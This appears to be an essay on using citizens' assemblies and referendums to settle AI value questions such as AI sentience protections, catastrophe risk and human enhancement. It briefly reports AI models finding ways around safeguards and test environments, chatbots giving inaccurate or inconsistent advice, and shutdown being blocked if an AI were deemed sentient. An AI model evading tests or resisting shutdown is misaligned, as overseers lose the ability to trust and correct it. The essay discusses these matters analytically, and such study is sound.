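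Real voters were never independent, since many of them read the same newspapers or attend the same churches, so the 98% overstates what a country would lose. The theorem also works in reverse. If a common misconception means that each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 99 is right about 2% of the time, and copying a decent adviser would be much better. People who consult the same adviser may also get different answers. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question. Mistakes like these would partly cancel out across voters, but that doesn't make the advice trustworthy.

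All the figures for being right assume that a right answer exists, as it does for a question such as whether the bill covers people with dementia. If there is no right answer to whether the law should let people choose to die, the second column of the table means nothing, but the third still applies, because it assumes only that voters would otherwise be evenly divided. If ten people copy one adviser, its choice wins 86% of the time, and if 30 do, the other 69 votes are almost irrelevant. The losers could fairly object that they had not lost to their fellow citizens' judgement, whether or not their own answer was correct.

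### Keeping the votes separate

Using several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If the 30 copiers split evenly among three independent advisers, each right 60% of the time, the majority's chance of being right would rise from 61% to about 84%. The benefit would be smaller if the advisers shared mistakes, which they may do even when they come from different companies, because the companies train them on much of the same text. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries and across different models.

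Developers can easily publish an adviser's instructions when those are all that distinguish it from an ordinary chatbot. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, for example, uses written rules to limit the risks of an existing model instead of training a new one. Journalists could read such rules and complain about them. But in the 2025 experiments, special training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, compared with 27% for changes to the instructions, so publishing the instructions would reveal only the weaker influence. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders could check for this by asking an adviser to make the best case for each side and comparing the results.

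Requiring every adviser to argue both sides would have helped the voter with the father and the brother, since neither story alone would have set the direction of the advice. But the two cases might not be equally accurate, and somebody would have to decide what the sides were, when the French convention on the end of life found eight. If voters think a challenging chatbot is biased and an agreeable one is fair, they will also leave the balanced adviser for one that flatters them, unless the law covers every adviser.

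There is better evidence for limiting the length and speed of replies, which removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But the limited AI still moved people by nearly ten points, and a voter with a complicated question may need a long answer.

Warnings work too, but they can also make accurate corrections less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions. Those who had been warned that it was politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots a little less in general.

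An assembly could set aside time without AI and have members write down their views before consulting it, as participants do with the Habermas Machine. A country can't easily require this of voters who have their own phones. Banning advisers in the last few days of a campaign would come too late for many people, since more than a third of the advisers' persuasive effect can remain after a month. The ban would stop them from persuading voters at the last minute, but a voter who heard a false rumour on the final evening couldn't check it with an AI adviser.

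### Letting the adviser vote

An adviser that knew a voter well enough could cast her vote for her. This would make voting much easier for the nearly three-fifths of eligible Slovenians who stayed home in each of the country's two votes on assisted dying.

*Generative AI voting* simulates such AI delegates. The researchers gave models information about voters, including their backgrounds, political interests and preferences among projects, and had them fill in ballots for three American presidential elections and a city's vote on local projects. They report in the subtitle that "fair collective choice is resilient to LLM biases and inconsistencies". That is encouraging for a city budget, where a fair counting method can give every group some of the projects it wants. But a referendum on assisted dying has only two outcomes, so a systematic error in the delegates' votes would directly bias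 the result.

Delegates that relied on a voter's background would also make many mistakes on a moral question. Weekly churchgoing was the best single predictor of how people voted on abortion in Ireland in 2018, but 38% of weekly churchgoers voted yes. A delegate that voted no for every weekly churchgoer would have misrepresented that 38%. Their views were the least predictable, and some of them must have thought hard before voting against their Church.

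Delegates with far more information about each person would make fewer mistakes, but if 99 of them ran on the same model and gave its own answer whenever they were uncertain, close votes would depend on the model. In the extreme case where they were all uncertain, the group would be right 60% of the time, the same as asking the model once. The undecided voter is one of these hard cases. She hasn't yet worked out how to weigh what happened to her father against what might happen to her brother, so a delegate would have to make the decision for her instead of carrying out one she had made.

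## Which value questions about advanced AI could a nation settle this way?

The assemblies and votes of the past suggest five tests for whether a country could settle a question about AI in the same way.

The country should be able to put the question as a choice among specific laws. Slovenians approved assisted dying in principle, then rejected the law their parliament wrote. New Zealanders approved a finished assisted dying act, which came into force a year later.

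Those affected by a decision should have a vote, or someone to speak for them. Gay couples could vote in Ireland's marriage referendum. A foetus cannot vote, but groups campaigning on its behalf addressed Ireland's Citizens' Assembly.

Assembly members should be able to hear evidence from people with no stake in the answer. Members of Ireland's assembly relied heavily on one barrister's advice about the constitution.

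A nation should have enough time to complete the process. Ireland took 31 months to go from the promise of an assembly to an abortion law, and France took more than three years after its convention ended.

Finally, the country should be able to revise its decision. In 2018, Irish voters removed the abortion amendment they had added to the constitution in 1983, and Taiwan's legislature improved its same-sex marriage law after four years.

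Questions can pass these tests to different degrees, and even abortion did not fully pass, because nobody can reverse an abortion or a pregnancy that the law forced a woman to continue. A question that does badly on one test may still be worth putting to the public, but the losing side will have a specific complaint. The table applies the tests to three moral questions.

| Test | Legal protection for AI systems that may be able to suffer | How much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster progress | Limits on altering human beings |
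|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among stated laws | Yes, such as a licensing scheme or a welfare law | Only as rules about what developers may do | Yes, one technique at a time |
| Vote or spokesman | People vote; AI systems would need a spokesman | Citizens vote; foreigners and future generations cannot | Adults vote; children whose genes parents alter cannot |
| Independent evidence | Poor, because no accepted test exists | Poor, because companies hold much of it | Fairly good on side effects, poor on distant ones |
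| Time | Uncertain | Least | Most |
| Chance to revisit | The law, but not any suffering in the meantime | A pause, but not a catastrophe | The law, but hardly any change that children inherit |

### Birch's panels

Scientists may be unable to say for a long time whether any AI system can suffer. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) proposes a way for governments to act in the meantime. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Scientists would judge only whether a being is a "sentience candidate", meaning that the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to design precautions. A citizens' panel would then judge which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

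Birch counts octopuses, crabs and adult insects as sentience candidates. He does not yet count language models, but he thinks scientists should investigate them. The obstacle is what he calls the gaming problem. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about pain, joy and the fear of death, so a model can claim convincingly to have feelings whether or not it has any. Researchers could avoid this by testing a model that has never seen such writing, but language models need so much text that nobody could remove every relevant passage. Birch therefore wants researchers to look inside the models for the kinds of processing that theories link to consciousness. When he wrote the book, they could not yet do this reliably.

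Birch has a general reason for not leaving the precautions to experts. In March 2020 British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools to slow the spread of Covid. They used their own values to weigh harm to children against harm to people the virus was likely to kill. Birch objects that a small group made this trade-off for everyone with no democratic process to examine it, though he doesn't claim that they weighed the harms wrongly.

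Parliaments are accountable to voters, but election campaigns bundle many issues together, and parties have little reason to look after beings who cannot vote. Referendums are hard to repeat whenever the evidence changes. Birch therefore proposes that a panel advise parliament, which could accept, amend or reject the panel's recommendations.

Birch's panel would have at least 150 members, who would talk in groups of 10 to 25 over about six days. On the first day they would decide whether to add members from affected groups, or people to speak for animals or AI systems. Officials would publish a shortlist of options beforehand, and people with a stake in the decision could force other feasible options onto it. Birch wants this rule because experts wrote the options for Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly that reported in 2020, and some radical options seem never to have reached its members.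 Other options were too vague to guide anybody. For example, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management, but political parties' planting targets ranged from 30 million to 100 million trees a year.

To see how Birch's panel would judge an option, take a proposal from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears that people could create suffering on a vast scale. He wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The panel would put four tests to it in turn:

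- Is it permissible in principle, given human rights law and the members' own values?
- Is it adequate, meaning that it brings the risk down to an acceptable level or as low as any permissible option could?
- Is it reasonably necessary, or would something milder do as much?
- Is it consistent with how the country treats comparable risks?

Birch doubts that the ban is reasonably necessary. A ban on projects that copy animal nervous systems or build what theories of consciousness describe would miss language models, and one wide enough to include them would stop almost the whole industry. He would rather require a licence for any work that carries even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, and grant it only to companies that follow a code of practice and are open about their work. Any option could also look inconsistent, because a country that lets farmers crowd hens into sheds would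 have to explain why it was protecting software, though it might respond by treating the hens better.

In 2021 and 2022 Birch answered questions from members of the public at panels on editing the genes of farm animals. They accepted what scientists told them about the science but often disagreed with the scientists about values. An expert report on the subject later treated intensive farming as "entrenched", while members of the public had seen that gene editing might entrench it further. This is Birch's own impression, but it counts against the fear that ordinary people will just repeat what experts think.

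### Where the division between experts and public breaks down

*Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, objects that Birch takes too little account of the values already present in the science. His own definition supports this, because deciding what would be "irresponsible" to ignore is a moral judgement. So does an example he gives. In 2010 a working group of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists noted that most pain neuroscientists think pain requires the cortex, and concluded that a foetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks. Birch calls this a fallacy, because the majority might be wrong. The working group was in effect deciding how much risk of error to accept, which he wants the public to decide. A panel could recover some control over such decisions by hearing from the dissenting scientists and deciding how strong the evidence must be before the law responds.

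Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that the advice to "err on the side of caution" leaves open which error to avoid. People who most want to spare fish pain will restrict fishing as soon as there is some evidence that fish feel it, and those who most want to protect people's liberty will allow fishing until the evidence is strong. Birch argues that denying the sentience of a sentient being tends to do terrible harm, while the opposite mistake does harm that is often milder and easier to control.

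Zuradzki asks for a justification of this priority that fits each field, and the case of AI shows why one is needed. If a government wrongly treats crabs as sentient, restaurants have to change how they kill them. If it wrongly treats an AI system as sentient and bans switching it off, people might be unable to stop a dangerous machine. This risk is a stronger argument against some protections than others. A rule against training a system in ways that might cause it distress would still let people shut it down.

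Panels may also be too timid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it hard to imagine them "acting boldly against widely entrenched human interests and practices". Adenitire fears that seeking agreement between people with very different ethical views will leave animals with only minimal protection, and the same could happen to AI systems. Adding members to speak for AI would only partly solve this, because the original members could still refuse. No panel has yet had to weigh a benefit its members enjoy every day against the possible suffering of a machine, so nobody knows how one would behave.

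### The comparison with abortion

The abortion dispute was also about which beings count morally, and opponents of abortion were speaking for beings who could not speak for themselves. Irish voters reached a decision anyway. But people who agree that a being can suffer may still disagree about what rights it has.

Birch thinks that human foetuses are sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, but he denies that abortion becomes wrong at that point. Most people believe that cows and pigs can suffer but do not conclude that they have a right to life. In his view, whether abortion is wrong depends mainly on whether the foetus is a person and on a woman's right to control her own body. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a woman may refuse to let a foetus use her body even if it is a person.

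AI raises the same two issues of suffering and personhood, and a country should vote on them separately. An AI system that can feel distress might deserve protection from it without having a right to keep running, own property or vote. Because AI involves no pregnancy, the competing claims are different, and are mostly about money, usefulness and people's ability to control a powerful technology.

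Unlike a foetus, an AI system can also argue its own case fluently to millions of people, but the gaming problem makes its arguments very poor evidence that it feels anything. Companies could train their systems to plead for protection if it suited them, or to deny having feelings if protection would be expensive. In Ireland, people on both sides knew what a foetus was, whereas members of an assembly on AI would first have to work out whether they were talking about a model, one running copy of it, or the character it plays in a conversation.

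Ireland also had campaign organisations ready to represent each side. AI systems have no comparable movement to speak for them, so organisers would have to find advocates and could easily pick weak ones.

### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

Birch's division of labour also applies to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Experts would estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, and assembly members would say how much risk is acceptable.

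An assembly on AI should hear those estimates as numbers, including the range when experts disagree. Birch recommends an agreed scale of words, like one the British government uses, though he finds fault with that scale. It uses "remote chance" for anything up to 5%. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, a 5% chance means 50 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means 1 million.

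Lawmakers can regulate what AI developers do, but they cannot hold them to a one-in-a-thousand limit on the chance of catastrophe, because nobody can measure that chance. An assembly could choose among leaving safety to the companies, licensing the most powerful systems after independent checks, and forbidding anyone to train more powerful ones for two years. Landemore and Tang observe that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. Under a licensing law, a company could have its licence suspended after such an incident until inspectors understood the cause.

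Independent evidence would be hard to get, because companies control access to their most advanced systems. But some of their employees disagree with them. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international slowdown. An assembly could invite some of these employees, along with colleagues who disagree with the request, if the law protected them from being fired for speaking.

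Most of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill could not vote in a national referendum. This weakens a decision to accept the risk more than a decision to refuse it. If Britain voted to go slowly, other countries might wait longer for medicines that British companies would have developed, but they could still develop those medicines themselves, whereas they could not opt out of the danger if Britain voted to go ahead. A country can also end a pause but cannot undo a catastrophe, which favours a pause with a fixed end date. But the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment cannot be undone either, so the length of the pause would matter a great deal.

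### Editing embryos, implants and ageing

Limits on altering human beings suit this method best, provided that voters consider one technique at a time. Swiss voters did this with a related subject, the genetic testing of embryos. In 2015 they approved a constitutional amendment that made it practical for doctors to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them, and in 2016 they approved the detailed law. About 62% voted yes each time. The Swiss constitution still forbids editing the genes of embryos, so allowing it would require another national vote.

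Much of the evidence would come from doctors and regulators who don't work for the companies selling the treatments. They can count side effects in trials, and the trials also give a country time to deliberate. But it will be decades before they know what an edited gene does in old age, or what happens to a society in which only rich parents can choose their children's traits.

An adult can decide whether to have a brain implant and can vote on the law about it, but a child whose parents edited her genes could do neither at the time, and may pass the change on to her own children. Some disabled people would also see a law encouraging parents to edit out their condition as a judgement on their lives. An assembly should include enough of them for every discussion group to have one, which Birch's rule on adding members would allow. People who want something the law forbids may travel for it,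 as thousands of Irish women did, so the assembly should hear how many would go abroad and what the state would do when they came home.

Evidence about sentience would not settle disputes over embryos. Many countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Birch thinks a much later limit would be enough if the only purpose were to avoid experiments on beings that might feel something, but says the rule also raises deep conflicts over values that have little to do with sentience. A voter who believes all human life is sacred would oppose the later limit even if she were sure the embryos felt nothing.

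### From mandate to law on AI protection

Suppose a government used the Irish sequence for AI systems that may be able to suffer. It would ask the assembly what protection, if any, the law should give them. The words "if any" would let members answer that no change was needed, as the wording did in France. The government would also promise to reply within a fixed time. Before the first meeting, a group of scientists would report on which systems were sentience candidates, and any members of the group who disagreed would write their own account.

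Organisers would draw 150 people by lot and pay them, using quotas based on whether people already believed that AI could have feelings. On the first weekend, members would choose who should speak for AI systems, such as philosophers, animal welfare campaigners or researchers who study how models work inside. Members could also learn about the gaming problem faster from a demonstration than from a lecture, by seeing the same chatbot produce a plea for protection and then, after a change in its instructions, a denial that it felt anything.

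Over the next weekends they would hear what scientists disagree about, what protection would cost companies and users, and whether it would make dangerous systems harder to control. Campaigners would have a day of their own. The last weekend would be for drafting and voting. The ballot might offer four laws:

1. AI systems remain property with no protection of their own.
2. Companies whose work might produce a sentience candidate need a licence and must follow a code of practice.
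3. Causing needless suffering to a listed system is a crime.
4. Nobody may build a sentience candidate for five years.

Members would rank all four options, because in a series of yes-or-no ballots the order of the votes could determine which option wins. They would vote separately on whether an AI system could ever become a legal person.

A parliamentary committee would then question experts and examine the recommendations in public, as Ireland's did for three months. The government would write a bill and hold a referendum on the finished text. Many countries could pass the bill without a referendum, but Birch suspects that one on AI welfare may eventually be necessary because the consequences for society would be so large. The bill should state what makes a system eligible for protection and let a regulator add to a list of protected systems, because a bill that named particular models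 would soon be out of date.

### The evidence would age during the process

Irish voters went to the polls 18 months after the Assembly first met on abortion, and what its members had learned about pregnancy was still true. What members of an assembly on AI learned might be out of date by the time of a vote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months (4.5 doublings). The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months. The table shows what each rate would mean at each stage of the Irish timetable.

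| Stage of the Irish timetable | Months after the first weekend | Growth if tasks double every four months | Growth if tasks double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly's final ballots | 5 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Assembly's report | 7 | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| Parliamentary committee's report | 13 | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Referendum | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| Act of parliament | 25 | 76 times | 12 times |

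Anthropic says that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take a person 12 hours. If assembly members heard about that system on their first weekend and the faster trend continued, systems could do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time of the vote. Voters might then be living with a tool that works alone for a month, when members had discussed one that somebody checks several times a week.

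The trend may not continue. The figures cover software tasks and come from Anthropic, which sells AI, and the growth has been uneven. In Anthropic's examples, task length grew more than 20-fold in the year to spring 2025 and eightfold in the year after. Anthropic accepts that the curve could flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. The research group METR, which measures these task lengths, could only estimate that one recent model managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because its tests had few tasks that were hard enough. So expert witnesses might not be able to tell an assembly how capable the newest systems were.

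The growth in what AI can do matters more for some questions than others. Birch stresses that intelligence and sentience don't always go together, so a system that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as likely to suffer. On that question, the evidence that would go out of date is about what AI systems are used for and what it would cost to protect them. The risk of catastrophe depends much more directly on what AI can do, so an assembly's judgement about it could be out of date before anybody voted on it. Evidence about embryo editing would age more slowly, unless AI sped up medical research.

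One remedy is to have members decide in advance what the law should require if a system shows certain signs of sentience or can do a month's work unsupervised. Birch similarly recommends a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should stay ahead of current technology and allow for where it might credibly go.

Another option is a standing assembly, which keeps meeting and periodically replaces some of its members. Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing decision-makers by lot, claims that such panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. Reconvening saves months of recruitment and teaching, but it doesn't shorten a referendum campaign. Members who serve for years also come to know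 far more than the public, and lobbyists have more time to influence them.

A country could also write a review date into the law. The bill on AI protection might expire after two years unless parliament renewed it, after a new assembly had reported. Frequent reviews would make it harder for companies to plan, and people who had just won a campaign would have to start again. Birch worries about repeated referendums, which is a reason for voters to approve the criteria once and for assemblies to revise how they apply. Voters would then have less say over the details, but any change to the criteria should go back to them.

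A cheaper check, which would also have helped in Ireland, is for organisers to bring the original members back for a weekend shortly before the referendum, tell them what has changed, and let them vote again. If many changed their minds, voters would learn that the recommendation was out of date, and if few did, opponents could no longer dismiss it as outdated.

### What to leave to experts

Even a fast assembly would be the wrong body for some decisions. In *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger Xiyue distinguishes four jobs that people often group together as governing AI. Xiyue argues that assemblies are suited to stating what a society values and judging afterwards whether institutions behaved acceptably, but not to finding out what went wrong in a technical incident or choosing how to respond to an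 emergency.

Diagnosing an AI incident takes specialist knowledge, and telling 150 people the details could help someone cause another. Emergencies also leave no time for weekends of discussion, so an assembly's role would be to set limits on officials beforehand.

Suppose engineers notice signs of distress in an AI system that thousands of hospitals rely on. Specialists would investigate whether the signs meant anything. The regulator would choose what to do within limits set by an earlier assembly. For example, it might be allowed to suspend new uses of the system at once but not to cut off patients who depend on it. A year later, an assembly would review whether the regulator had kept to those limits and whether they had been sensible. The reviewers should be different people from those who set the limits, so that nobody judges their own decisions.

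The division is useful, but the jobs overlap. Specialists would make some value choices during the diagnosis, because deciding whether a system's behaviour counts as distress involves a moral judgement about how much evidence is enough. Reviewers would also need the facts of the incident, and the reasons for withholding them from an assembly during the emergency might still apply a year later. A government could let a few members see the facts under a duty of secrecy, as jurors and ethics panels sometimes do, but the rest of the public would have to trust those members.

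### The case for letting the people decide

If neither voters nor parliament settle these questions, AI companies will decide how to treat their systems and how fast to develop them, and clinics will decide which alterations to sell. Waiting for scientists to prove that AI can suffer would leave it unprotected in the meantime. An assembly and a vote would let everyone see and challenge decisions that few people otherwise could.

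A country also has no group of experts to whom it could hand the moral part. Birch, himself a professional philosopher, says that ethicists can explain a conflict of values but have no special authority to resolve it. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say while people still disagree, and the losers can try again. Ireland settled abortion this way, and a country could reasonably ask the losers of a vote on AI to accept the result on the same terms.

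### The case against

Majority rule has authority because it gives an equal say to the people it binds. If AI systems can suffer, a referendum on whether to protect them would be a vote among their owners and users, who benefit if the answer is no. A majority vote of white Americans in 1850 could not have made slavery acceptable. Before people could rely on the result of a referendum, they would have to know who ought to have a vote, which is part of what the referendum would decide. Philosophers of democracy call this the boundary problem. Appointing a spokesman for AI systems in a citizens' assembly can make sure that members consider those systems, but it doesn't give the systems any power.

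Voters could also make the opposite mistake. Those who spend hours a day talking to a chatbot that seems to love them may grant it rights because it acts as if it has feelings. Many voters would also ask an AI how to vote, and the company behind it would have a direct interest in the result.

Opponents of abortion could make the same objection to the Irish vote, since no foetus took part. If the objection is sound, it undermines that referendum and every law that people make about animals, yet few would conclude that parliaments may not pass animal welfare laws. A better conclusion is that a vote can settle what people will do for now without settling what they owe to beings who had no part in it.

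On that view, how long the decision lasts matters a great deal. A licensing law that expires after two years commits a country to very little about what AI systems are, and it would give them some protection if they turned out to be sentient. A constitutional clause that declared them property forever, or granted them full legal personhood, would bind later citizens who are likely to know much more about them.
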